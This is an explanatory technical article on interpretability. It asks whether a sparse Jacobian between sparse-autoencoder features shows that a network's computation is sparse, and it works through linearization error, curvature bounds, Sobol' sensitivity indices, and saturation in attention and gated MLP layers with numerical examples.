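# Does a sparse Jacobian show that a neural network's computation is sparse?

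## What do a sparse Jacobian and a sparse computation mean?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of neural networks through their internal calculations. They would like those calculations to be sparse, meaning that each quantity inside a network depends on only a few others. They often judge this from derivatives, which measure how fast one quantity changes when another changes very slightly. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives at one input, and it is sparse when most of its entries are near zero. A claim that the network's computation is sparse also covers large changes and many inputs.

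### The layer and its features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector, and updates these vectors in a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token alone. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write the MLP layer used in GPT-2 and similar models as

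$$y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here x is the layer's input vector and y is its output vector. The matrices W and the constants b are learned in training, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A simple choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most recent language models use a variant in which one signal, called a gate, multiplies another.

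For example, a layer might have two non-negative inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b). The output p is the sum of the two neurons, and the output q is twice ReLU(b). When a is 5 and b is 1, the neurons equal 4 and 1, so p is 5 and q is 2. When a is 1 and b is 5, the neurons equal 0 and 5, so p is 5 and q is 10. The output p always equals the larger of a and b.

Single entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret, so researchers rewrite the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. They call these directions features, and the weight of each feature is its coefficient. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) describes the steps an SAE follows: an encoder gives every feature a score, a selection rule determines which features get a nonzero coefficient, and a decoder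 adds up the selected directions to rebuild the vector.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that multiplies matching entries and adds the results gives these directions scores of 3, 4 and 5. Five times (0.6, 0.8) is exactly (3, 4), so one feature describes a vector that otherwise needs two numbers. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the vector has entries, so that a combination of a few directions can approximate any vector that occurs in practice.

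TopK selection keeps the k features with the largest positive scores and sets all the others to zero. With k equal to 1, the example keeps (0.6, 0.8) with coefficient 5 and discards the features with scores of 3 and 4. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) and pointed out that the rest of the calculation is linear once the k features are chosen, so the choice is the autoencoder's only nonlinearity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied TopK to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it fixes the number of active features directly. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, select 16 of 32,768 features at each token, according to Li.

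The rebuilt vector usually only approximates the original. For example, the same toy dictionary gives (3, 3.5) a top score of 4.6 and rebuilds it as (2.76, 3.68). Li found that the public Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4 leave 12.5 and 14.8 percent of the variance unexplained. A graph of dependences between features therefore omits some of what passes through the model, even if we measure its edges accurately.

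### From derivatives to edges

A partial derivative is the rate at which a function changes when one variable moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For the function x² + 3y at x = 2 and y = 1, the partial derivative is 4 with respect to x and 3 with respect to y. A function with several outputs has a partial derivative for each pair of output and input. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input.

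The small layer above has a Jacobian with four entries. At a = 5 and b = 1, raising a by 0.01 raises p by 0.01 and leaves q alone. Raising b by 0.01 lowers one neuron by 0.01 and raises the other by the same amount, so p does not move, while q rises by 0.02. At a = 1 and b = 5 the neuron ReLU(a − b) is off, and p follows b instead. The two Jacobians are

$$J(5,1)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J(1,5)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

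Each is half zeros, though not in the same places.

To study a real MLP layer in this way, researchers put one SAE at its input and another at its output, and treat the layer as a function from input coefficients to output coefficients. They then draw a graph with a node for each feature and an edge wherever an output feature depends on an input feature. They count a large Jacobian entry as evidence for an edge.

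Jacobian entries between selected features are rarely exactly zero, so deciding which entries are large requires a threshold. Farnik and colleagues count entries whose absolute value exceeds 0.01, among other cut-offs. In one of the layers they examined, the median coefficient of an input feature was 2.5. If the slope stayed constant, an entry of 0.01 would therefore correspond to a change of about 0.025 in the output feature when a typical input feature drops to zero. The count means little without the scale of the coefficients, because multiplying every output of a layer by 0.1 shrinks every entry tenfold. Fewer entries then pass the threshold, although every output still depends on the same inputs.

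### Why researchers want few edges

A layer can be hard to understand even when its features are interpretable. Farnik and colleagues compare this to reading source code. A programmer can reason about a Python function that takes 5 arguments and returns one variable, but a function that takes 32,000 arguments is close to hopeless, even if every argument has a clear name. They conclude that reverse-engineering language models seems to require finding sparse connections. They also want to find these connections without supervision, because earlier work on circuits (small subgraphs that carry out a particular task) requires a researcher to choose the task first, and a language model performs too many tasks to go through by hand.

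The argument shows why sparse connections would be useful, but not that a trained network is likely to have them. The network could in principle be a function of 32,000 inputs that nobody can write in a shorter form.

Gao and colleagues looked for sparse effects without using derivatives. They removed SAE features one at a time at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed at that token and later ones, 16 tokens in all. They counted the affected scores by dividing the square of the summed absolute changes by the sum of the squared changes. For changes of 3, 3, 0 and 0, this gives 36 divided by 18, or 2. Removing one feature affected an effective 10 to 14 percent of the scores, while removing one coordinate of the activation vector affected 60 percent. However, the experiment measured effects on the model's final output, and 10 percent of the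 scores is still a large number.

### Why they use derivatives to find them

The exact way to learn whether one internal quantity affects another is to change the first and rerun the network. Activation patching does this by replacing an internal activation, usually with its value from a different prompt, and rerunning the rest of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value and observes how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

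Each replacement requires a forward pass, which is one run of the network. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* describes this as acceptable for small models or coarse replacements, but impractical for testing single neurons or every pair of attention heads. Kramár and colleagues, in *AtP* (2024), put the number of candidate parts in the largest models at billions or more.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation as the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, multiplied by the change in the activation. This takes less compute than making each replacement separately, because one backward pass, the procedure also used to train neural networks, computes the derivatives of one output with respect to every internal quantity. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give estimates for all the candidate parts on a pair of prompts. *Attribution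 Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses the same estimate to score edges instead of parts.

A full Jacobian takes more compute because each backward pass covers only one output. The standard procedure needs k passes for k selected output features, though Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for GPT-2-style layers that needs only three matrix multiplications and some minor steps. Once computed, the derivatives can be reused for any number of hypothetical interventions. Li notes that one derivative calculation per selected feature covers every rescaling of that feature, and that adding the results covers every combination of features. The advantage is smaller when the layers are close together, because rerunning the computation between them is fast. When Li timed an improved form of the derivative graph between one layer and the next, exact recomputation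 was still faster for the numbers of interventions tested.

What the estimate leaves out is the linearization error, the difference between the exact effect of a change and the effect predicted from the derivative. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define it for a score M that depends on an activation h, when a replacement changes h by δ:

$$E = \big[M(h+\delta)-M(h)\big] - \nabla M(h)\cdot\delta$$

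The term in brackets is what activation patching measures, and the last term is the attribution patching estimate. For M(h) = h² at h = 3, the derivative is 6. Increasing h by 0.5 has a predicted effect of 3 and an exact effect of 3.25, so the error is 0.25. The error arises because the slope changes between h = 3 and h = 3.5. The rate at which the slope changes is the curvature, and the Hessian is the table of second derivatives that describes it.

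Predictions from derivatives can also be wrong when the curvature at the starting point is zero. In the small layer at a = 5 and b = 1, the output p has zero slope and zero curvature in b, so the predicted effect of changing b is zero. Raising b to 3 does leave p at 5, but raising b to 9 increases p by 4, to 9. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 where b passes 5, and this jump can't be detected from derivatives at b = 1.

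### Three claims that "sparse" can make

The output p, the larger of a and b, is enough to separate three claims that often share one word.

A function is *locally sparse* at an input when most entries of its Jacobian are near zero there. At a = 5 and b = 1, the output p has a derivative of 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b. So p has one of two possible edges, and by this standard b does not matter.

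A function is *sparse over a range* when most outputs stay nearly constant as one input variable moves through a stated range and the others stay fixed. With a fixed at 5, p is constant while b runs from 0 to 5, so b still does not matter over that range. If b runs from 0 to 10, p doubles by the end, so b does matter. The Jacobian at the starting point is the same in both cases. Anyone who claims that a function is sparse over a range therefore has to name the range, and a sensible choice is the set of values the variable takes when the model processes ordinary text.

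A function is *globally sparse* when one fixed small set of edges suffices for every input in a stated set. If a and b can each lie anywhere between 0 and 10, p is not globally sparse either. At a = 1 and b = 5 its only edge comes from b, so a graph that is correct for both inputs needs both edges. The gap between the local and global edge counts grows with the number of variables. The largest of 1,000 numbers depends locally on exactly one of them at every input without a tie, so it can average one edge per input even though a fixed graph that works for all inputs needs all 1,000.

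The kind of sparsity needed depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to remove or amplify a feature in a running model needs sparsity over the range of the planned change. Comparing a layer to a Python function of 5 arguments requires global sparsity, because a function's argument list is the same on every call. The Jacobian at one input can show only local sparsity. Activation patching measures the effect of a particular change without linearization error, but Heimersheim and Nanda caution that its results hold only for the kinds of prompts in the experiment.

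We therefore need to know when we can infer a sparse computation from a sparse Jacobian, and how large the error is when we can't. Farnik and colleagues write that a sparse computational graph implies a sparse Jacobian, but that "a sparse Jacobian does not in and of itself imply a sparse computational graph". They justify using the Jacobian anyway mainly by experiment, having found that most output features in the MLP layers they tested responded almost linearly to a change in a single input feature.

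## When does a zero derivative prove that there is no dependence?

A zero in a Jacobian can mean that an output never depends on an input, or only that the output is flat with respect to that input at the point where we took the derivative. For one input variable and one output, calculus gives exact conditions for distinguishing the two cases. With weaker information, we can still bound how large a hidden dependence can be.

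### Zero at a point and zero along an interval

A zero derivative at a single point does not prove that a function's output is independent of its input. The function x² has slope 0 at x = 0, but its value changes from 0 at that point to 9 at x = 3.

If the derivative exists and is zero at every point of an interval, the function is constant on that interval. This is because the change in a smooth function is the sum of its slopes along the way:

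$$f(x_1)-f(x_0)=\int_{x_0}^{x_1} f'(t)\,dt$$

If every slope in the integral is zero, the change is zero too. For a function of several inputs, the same argument works along a line where only one input changes. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) uses this argument to prove that, for functions with continuous derivatives, an output is independent of an input if and only if the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is zero at every possible input. Conversely, if an output does not depend on an input, changing that input has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero everywhere.

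Because of this equivalence, a nonzero entry at one input proves that an edge exists, but zeros at any finite number of inputs don't rule one out.

A zero derivative proves that there is no dependence only if we can recover the function's changes by integrating its slope. A step function that equals 0 below x = 2 and 1 from there on has zero slope wherever a slope exists, but it still rises by 1. Requiring continuity does not rule out all such cases. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, mention the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 without any jump although its slope is zero almost everywhere (the exceptional points have a total length of zero).

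A network built from linear maps and ReLUs meets this condition. Along any line, its output is continuous and its slope changes at only finitely many points, so the total change in the output is the sum of the changes over each piece. If the slope is zero on every piece, the output is constant. TopK selection does not meet the condition, because a feature's coefficient drops from a positive value straight to zero when the feature leaves the top k.

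The interval must also have no gaps. Roustant and colleagues consider an input that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper one, rising only between 1 and 2. Its derivative is then zero at every input that occurs. TopK selection can create a similar gap, since a coefficient is either zero or at least as large as the k-th largest score at that token. Derivatives at tokens where the feature is active do not measure what happens as the coefficient crosses the gap to zero.

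### A bound from curvature

In practice a researcher usually knows the slope at one starting point, and it is small without being exactly zero. To say anything about larger changes we need a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose that the curvature, the second derivative, never exceeds M in absolute value between the starting point and the end point. If the slope at the start is s, then after a distance t it is at most |s| + Mt in absolute value. Adding up these slopes over a distance d gives

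$$|f(x+d)-f(x)|\;\le\;\int_0^d \big(|s|+Mt\big)\,dt\;=\;|s|\,d+\tfrac12 M d^2$$

For example, suppose the slope is 0.001, M is 0.1 and the distance is 2.5, which is the median coefficient that Farnik and colleagues found in one layer. The slope contributes 0.0025 and the curvature contributes 0.3125, so the output can change by up to 0.315. More than 99 percent of this comes from the curvature, which the Jacobian does not contain. The function 0.001x + 0.05x² reaches this bound between x = 0 and x = 2.5.

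A count of Jacobian entries with a cut-off of 0.01 would leave this edge out, but its effect could be more than twelve times that of a linear edge exactly at the cut-off, which has an effect of 0.025. We could guarantee that this edge's effect stays below 0.025 only if we knew that M is at most 0.0072.

The bound grows with the square of the distance the feature moves, so halving that distance from 2.5 to 1.25 lowers the bound from 0.315 to about 0.079. This is why a Jacobian can accurately predict the effect of slightly adjusting a feature but not the effect of removing it.

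The bound describes the worst case. A real function may curve upwards and then downwards, in which case it changes by less than the bound. M has to bound the second derivative along the whole path, so computing that derivative at the starting input isn't enough to find M.

For some MLP layers we can calculate a valid M from the weights. GPT-2 uses a nonlinearity named GELU, a smoothed ReLU whose second derivative never exceeds about 0.8. Suppose that raising an input feature by 1 shifts the input of hidden neuron i by wᵢ, and that this neuron contributes to the score of the output feature with weight vᵢ. The second derivative of the score is then a sum of the terms vᵢwᵢ²φ″, one for each neuron, so we can use

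$$M = 0.8\sum_i |v_i|\,w_i^2$$

This bound is safe but probably much too large in a layer with thousands of neurons, because it is calculated as if every neuron were at its point of greatest curvature and no two contributions cancelled.

A ReLU has no finite M because its slope jumps, but we can use the jumps themselves to bound the change. If the slope jumps by J at a distance t from the start, the jump can add at most |J|(d − t) to the total change, because the new slope applies only to the remaining distance. For example, the small layer's output p is the larger of a and b. If we start at a = 5 and b = 1 and increase b, the slope of p in b jumps from 0 to 1 after a distance of 4. For a move from b = 1 to b = 9, the bound is therefore 1 × (8 − 4) = 4, which equals the actual change in p, from 5 to 9. To use this method, we have to know where the jumps are.

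### Slopes averaged over many inputs

Engineers face a similar problem when they want to know which inputs of an expensive simulation they can ignore. Their field, sensitivity analysis, has a standard measure of dependence over a range, the Sobol' total index. To compute it, draw an input at random, redraw only variable i, and record the change in the output. Then average the squares of many such changes, take half, and divide by the variance D of the output:

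$$S_i=\frac{1}{2D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here x′ is the input x with variable i redrawn, and 𝔼 is the average. The index is the share of the output's variance that involves variable i, alone or together with other variables. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009) note in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* that the index is zero if and only if the output does not depend on the variable. An engineer might ignore a variable whose index is below 5 percent.

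The index requires many runs of the simulation, so Sobol' and Kucherenko looked for a cheaper substitute. They took the square of the partial derivative and averaged it over all inputs:

$$\nu_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, they proved that

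$$S_i\;\le\;\frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 D}$$

The proof first splits f into a part that does not involve variable i and a remainder u, which averages to zero over variable i for any fixed values of the other variables. The average of u² equals Sᵢ times D. By a classical inequality, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that averages to zero has a mean square of at most 1/π² times its mean squared slope. This is plausible because such a function must rise or fall to get far from zero. Applying the inequality to u along variable i and averaging over the other variables gives the result. The constant can't be improved, since half a cosine wave makes the two sides equal.

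Inequalities of this kind are called Poincaré inequalities, and their constant depends on the input's distribution. For an input uniformly distributed between a and b, the constant is (b − a)²/π² (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012, *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*). For a normally distributed input, it is the input's variance.

For the output p, averaging the squared derivatives over inputs reveals the edges from both a and b, although no single Jacobian contains both. Let a and b be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10. The derivative with respect to b is 1 at half of the inputs and 0 at the rest, so the mean squared derivative is 0.5. The variance of p is about 5.56, so the bound on the index of b is 0.91, compared with a true index of 0.6. By symmetry, the same numbers hold for a.

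*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) gives a second upper bound that is often closer. It multiplies each squared slope by x(1 − x)/2, where x is the input on a scale from 0 to 1, so slopes near the ends of the range count for less. For p, this lowers the bound from 0.91 to 0.75. If the function is linear in the variable, the second bound is exact, while the first is about 22 percent too high.

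A small mean squared derivative is good evidence that a variable is unimportant, but a large one is poor evidence that it matters. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a function of four variables in which the first two have the same total index, 0.289. The derivative-based upper bound on that index is 0.354 for the first variable and 0.938 for the second, because the function contains the fifth power of the second variable and is very steep in places. Lamboni and colleagues saw the same pattern on a test function with 20 inputs, only ten of which have a real influence. One influential input had an index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. Two of the unimportant inputs, with indices of 0.002 and 0.003, had bounds of 0.002 and 0.014. The method is therefore better at ruling out edges than at ranking the ones that remain.

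When an input has a normal distribution with variance σ², there is also a lower bound. Kucherenko and Song derive it from the plain average of the slope, and together the two bounds read

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]\right)^2\;\le\; S_i\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The two sides differ by σᵢ²/D times the variance of the slope across inputs. If the slope is the same everywhere, the two sides are equal, and the derivative at one input is enough to compute the numerator of the index exactly. The more the slope varies across inputs, the less we can learn from a single Jacobian.

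### Where the average breaks down

Lamboni and colleagues' version of the bound requires that the inputs be independent, that the output and its derivative have finite mean squares, and that each input have a continuous density without gaps. The features of a language model can violate several of these conditions at once.

A step function shows why the formula requires smoothness. Suppose the only input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the output is 0 when the input is below one half and 1 when it is above. The output's variance is 0.25, and the input's total index is 1 because nothing else influences the output. But the slope is zero at every input except one half, so the mean squared derivative is 0 and the formula would limit the index to 0.

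If a steep ramp of width w replaces the jump, the slope on the ramp is 1/w and a fraction w of the inputs fall on it, so the mean squared derivative is 1/w. As the ramp narrows, this average grows without limit, and the bound remains true but becomes useless. The average falls to zero and the bound becomes false only at the jump itself, where the slope does not exist.

In practice, a smooth function that switches quickly can mislead us as much as a jump if we estimate the average from a sample. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, the true mean squared derivative is 1,000. But if we draw 1,000 inputs at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none falls on the ramp, and then our estimate is exactly 0.

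When features don't vary independently, the derivatives can also be zero at every input that occurs even though the output depends on the features. Suppose that two features always have equal coefficients in ordinary text, and that the output is the square of their difference. The output and both derivatives are then 0 at every input that occurs, so the mean squared derivatives are 0 too. But if a researcher changes one coefficient from 3 to 5 and leaves the other at 3, the output rises to 4. The average misses this dependence because it covers only inputs that occur, and changing one feature alone creates an input that doesn't. The missed dependence is harmless in a description of how the model handles ordinary text, but it matters to someone who plans to edit the feature.

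### Edges as average slopes

Average slopes are also useful as a definition of an edge. Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, tried to learn from data which variables in a system influence which others. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. In a linear model the coefficient of each variable can serve as the weight of an arrow. Nonlinear functions have no such coefficient, so Zheng and colleagues used the size of the derivative over all inputs:

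$$W_{kj}=\sqrt{\int\left(\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}\right)^2 dx}$$

The weight of the arrow from variable k to variable j is zero if and only if the function for j is independent of variable k. This result requires the function and its derivatives to have finite square integrals over the whole space of possible inputs, which excludes functions with jumps.

*Kernel-Based Differentiable Learning of Non-Parametric Directed Acyclic Graphical Models* (2024) uses a similar formula but averages over the data distribution, estimating the result as the root mean square of the derivative at the observed data points. This is easier to compute and corresponds to averaging the squared entries of many Jacobians taken on real text. It also makes the definition depend on the data, and in the example of the two equal features, the formula gives both edges a weight of zero.

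For neural networks, Zheng and colleagues replaced the integral with a test on the weights. If every first-layer weight attached to an input is zero, the output cannot depend on that input. They proved that any function an MLP can compute without depending on an input can also be computed by an MLP whose first-layer weights for that input are all zero, so imposing this condition excludes none of these functions. A network trained without the condition may still be independent of an input that has nonzero weights, for example when two identical neurons contribute with opposite signs and cancel.

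### Dependences traced through a program

If we have the program that computes a function, we can follow its operations instead of sampling its slopes. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) does this to speed up automatic differentiation, which obtains derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation of a program. When two columns of a Jacobian never have a nonzero entry in the same row, one pass can compute both. The paper's test case is a simulated chemical reaction on a grid, where each cell interacts only with its neighbours. The largest version has 73,728 inputs and as many outputs. More than 99.9 percent of its Jacobian is zero, and 10 passes are enough to compute all of it.

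The shortcut requires a list, made beforehand, of the entries that could be nonzero. If the list includes extra entries, the calculation takes longer but the result is still correct. If an entry is missing, the program may combine two derivatives that it can't separate again, and the result may be wrong. Hill and Dalle therefore accept extra entries to avoid missing any. Interpretability researchers have good reason to do the same, since a missed edge makes a network look sparser than it is.

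To build the list, their software stores with each number the set of inputs it may depend on. When an operation combines two numbers, the software merges their sets. The *local* version also uses the current values. For max(5, 1), it keeps only the first number's set, because a small change in the second number has no effect. The *global* version keeps both sets, because either number could be larger at some other input. A local pattern is more precise but can change from one input to the next, while a global pattern holds for every input and only has to be calculated once.

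We can apply both versions to the output p at a = 5 and b = 1. If the program computes p as max(a, b), the local pattern contains only a and the global pattern contains both variables. The small layer computes the same p as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). Both neurons are on at this input, so the union of their sets contains a and b. The true derivative with respect to b is zero because the two contributions of b cancel, but the software can't detect this because it doesn't keep the sizes of the derivatives. The overestimate is useful here because the cancellation ends once b exceeds a. The local pattern can therefore differ between two programs that compute the same function.

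A global pattern covers every input, but it describes only derivatives, so an absent entry does not prove independence if the computation contains jumps. For example, Hill and Dalle classify rounding as an operation with zero derivative everywhere, which is correct for their purpose. A program that rounds its only input therefore has an empty global pattern, although its output changes whenever the input crosses from one rounding interval to the next.

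*NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) describes how engineers usually find the dependences of a program that they can run but can't inspect. They change each input slightly at one representative point to compute the Jacobian, then assume that any entry that is zero there is zero everywhere. We make the same inference when we treat one sparse Jacobian as evidence of a sparse computation. Entries that are zero only at the chosen point are more common than one might expect, because engineers often start from a design that is already close to optimal, where many derivatives are near zero.

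Sharpe replaces the small change with NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. Almost any arithmetic operation on a NaN returns another NaN, so Sharpe sets one input to NaN, runs the program, and checks which outputs become NaN. For x² at x = 0, the ordinary method finds no dependence, but a NaN input reveals it by producing a NaN output. On a model of aircraft wing weight with 38 inputs and 37 outputs, Sharpe's method found dozens of dependences that the ordinary method had missed.

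The method wrongly reports that x − x depends on x, because subtracting one NaN from another gives NaN rather than zero. Such false positives are usually tolerable. More seriously, the method can miss dependences in one branch of an if-statement, because a program normally runs only the other. When Sharpe changed one input to add a supporting strut to the wing, the pattern of dependences changed too. He suggests merging the patterns from every setting tried, but calls this a heuristic and notes that branches controlled by continuous variables remain a problem.

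These methods work well for simulations in which most connections are absent by design. But in an ordinary MLP layer, every input entry feeds into every hidden neuron, and every neuron feeds into every output entry, so a global trace would usually mark every output as dependent on every input. NaN propagation would do the same even if some weights were exactly zero, because zero times NaN is NaN. Neither method distinguishes a weight of 0.0001 from a weight of 10. For such a layer, a useful claim of sparsity must be about how large the effects are over a stated range of inputs.

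## How do gates, saturation and redundancy hide a dependence?

Many functions inside a language model, including MLP neurons, attention and gates, are flat at some inputs and steep at others, so a Jacobian taken where the function is flat can miss a strong dependence. For some functions, even removing a variable does not reveal that the output depends on it.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave a standard example with a single input in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017):

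$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output equals x when x is below 1, and equals 1 otherwise. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the predicted effect of setting x to 0 is also 0, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. The second derivative at x = 2 is also 0, so it doesn't reveal the error, although the bound for slopes that jump gives the correct limit of 1.

Smooth nonlinearities never become exactly flat, but their slopes can fall below any practical threshold. A GELU neuron with an input of −4 has a slope of about −0.0005. If its input rises by 5, the change in output predicted from this slope is −0.0025, but the actual change is 0.84.

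One remedy is to compare the input with a reference input. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. For the function above, a reference of 0 gives a ratio of (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the actual change in output. With a reference of 1.5, the ratio is 0 because the output is the same at 1.5 and at 2. The method therefore describes only the change from the chosen reference to the input. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan and colleagues, also uses a reference but averages the slopes on the path between it and the input.

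### Attention weights

Attention saturates as well. For each earlier position, an attention head computes a score from two vectors, a query at the current token and a key at the earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With two positions, the weight on one of them is w = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the other position's score. The derivative of w with respect to d is w(1 − w). At d = −6, the weight is 0.0025 and the derivative is almost the same. The table compares predicted and exact changes in the weight.

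| Start | Change in d | Predicted change in weight | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = −6 | +8 | +0.02 | +0.88 |
| d = 2 | −8 | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| d = −6 | +12 | +0.03 | +0.995 |

The top two rows describe the change between the same two states, in opposite directions. The prediction is about 45 times too small if we start from the flat end, but nearly right if we start from the other end. So whether an edge shows up can depend on which prompt a researcher treats as the original. In the bottom row both ends are flat, so swapping the prompts does not help.

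In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues found this error in the language model Pythia-12B. In one test, the model names the country a city is in, and the two prompts are about Barcelona and Beijing. They ranked the queries, keys and other parts of the attention heads first by their exact effects and then by the effects that attribution patching estimated. Many queries and keys with large exact effects ranked far too low in the second ranking. For many of these, patching changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests that the softmax caused the error.

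Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and to use the derivative only for what comes after them. For a query or key n, the estimate of its effect on the model's score M becomes

$$\hat I(n)=\big(w_{\text{patched}}-w_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial w}$$

If M rises by 3 per unit of the weight in the table's top row, the ordinary estimate is 0.06 and the corrected estimate is 2.6. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, because the rest of the network does not have to run again. In the city test, the correction accounted for most of Kramár and colleagues' improvement. They avoided a similar problem in MLP neurons by patching each neuron's output, which comes after the nonlinearity. This choice does not affect exact patching, but it makes the derivative estimate more accurate. Any later nonlinearity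 can still cause errors.

A small weight a grows to one half when its score rises by about log(1/a), using the natural logarithm, and the other scores stay fixed. This is because raising the score of a weight w by δ multiplies the ratio w/(1 − w) by e^δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a version of this with a margin on both sides in *Whose Effect Is It?*. With a margin of 2, a rise of at most log(1/a) − 2 leaves the weight at about 0.12 or less, and a rise of at least log(1/a) + 2 brings it to 0.88 or more.

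An attention weight of 0.0025 rises to one half if its score increases by about 6 and the other scores stay fixed. A weight of one in a million needs an increase of 13.8, only 2.3 times as much, although its derivative with respect to the score is about 2,500 times smaller. So a tiny derivative is poor evidence that an attention weight will stay small under a larger change in its score.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also showed that this matters in trained models. In six small models, they trained directions in the activations so that copying the activation's component along a direction from one prompt to another would switch the model's answer. They also used derivatives alone to predict the largest effect any single direction could have at each place (one region of the sentence at one layer). At 4,894 of 18,221 places, at least one trained direction exceeded this predicted maximum. Freezing all later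 attention weights removed 85 percent of the trained directions' effect at those places. These directions are unusual because training selected them for large effects. For directions found without such training, the exact effects were typically within a few percent of the predicted ones.

### Gated MLP layers

In a gated MLP layer, each hidden neuron is the product of a gate and a value. Both begin as linear functions of the layer's input x, and the gate then passes through a nonlinearity φ:

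$$h_i=\varphi(g_i)\,v_i,\qquad g=Gx,\quad v=Vx$$

The original gated linear unit (GLU) uses the sigmoid function, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The SwiGLU variant, common in recent language models, uses gσ(g) instead. By the product rule, the derivative of neuron i with respect to input j is

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}=\varphi(g_i)\,V_{ij}+\varphi'(g_i)\,v_i\,G_{ij}$$

The term with V describes the path through the value, and it vanishes when the gate is closed (φ is zero). The term with G describes the path through the gate, and it vanishes when φ is flat or the value is zero.

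A neuron with a ReLU gate, for example, computes h = ReLU(a) · b, where a controls the gate and b is the value.

| a | b | h | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

At a = −1 and b = 2, the gate is closed and both edges are missing. The zero for b is reliable over any range because changing b alone can't open the gate, but the zero for a is misleading because raising a to 3 lifts the output to 6. At a = 3 and b = 0, the zero for a is reliable because the product stays at 0 for every value of a. Each reliable zero holds only while the other variable is fixed. A graph that is correct at all three inputs must include both edges.

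A SwiGLU gate never closes completely on the negative side. At g = −6, φ is −0.015 and its slope is −0.012. If the value is 2 and g rises by 8, the change in the neuron predicted from that slope is −0.20, but the exact change is +3.55, so the prediction has the wrong sign. φ also has a minimum near g = −1.28, where its slope is zero. An input that reaches the neuron only through the gate therefore has no edge in the Jacobian at that point, even though the value still passes through, multiplied by −0.28.

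For the whole layer, with an output matrix W₂, the Jacobian is

$$J=W_2\big[\mathrm{diag}(\varphi(g))\,V+\mathrm{diag}(\varphi'(g)\odot v)\,G\big]$$

where diag places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A GPT-2-style layer has only one such term. The gated Jacobian isn't much harder to compute, but an entry can now also be near zero because the path through the gate and the path through the value cancel.

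Researchers know less about sparse decompositions of gated layers than of ungated ones. Farnik and colleagues derived their fast Jacobian formula for the ungated GPT-2 form, and the nearly linear responses they reported would be less informative in a gated layer. In the example above, h is exactly linear in b for every fixed a, so a test that varies only b finds no error. Yet the slope in b is 0 when a is −1 and 3 when a is 3, so an edge can be missing at one input and strong at another even when the test result is perfect.

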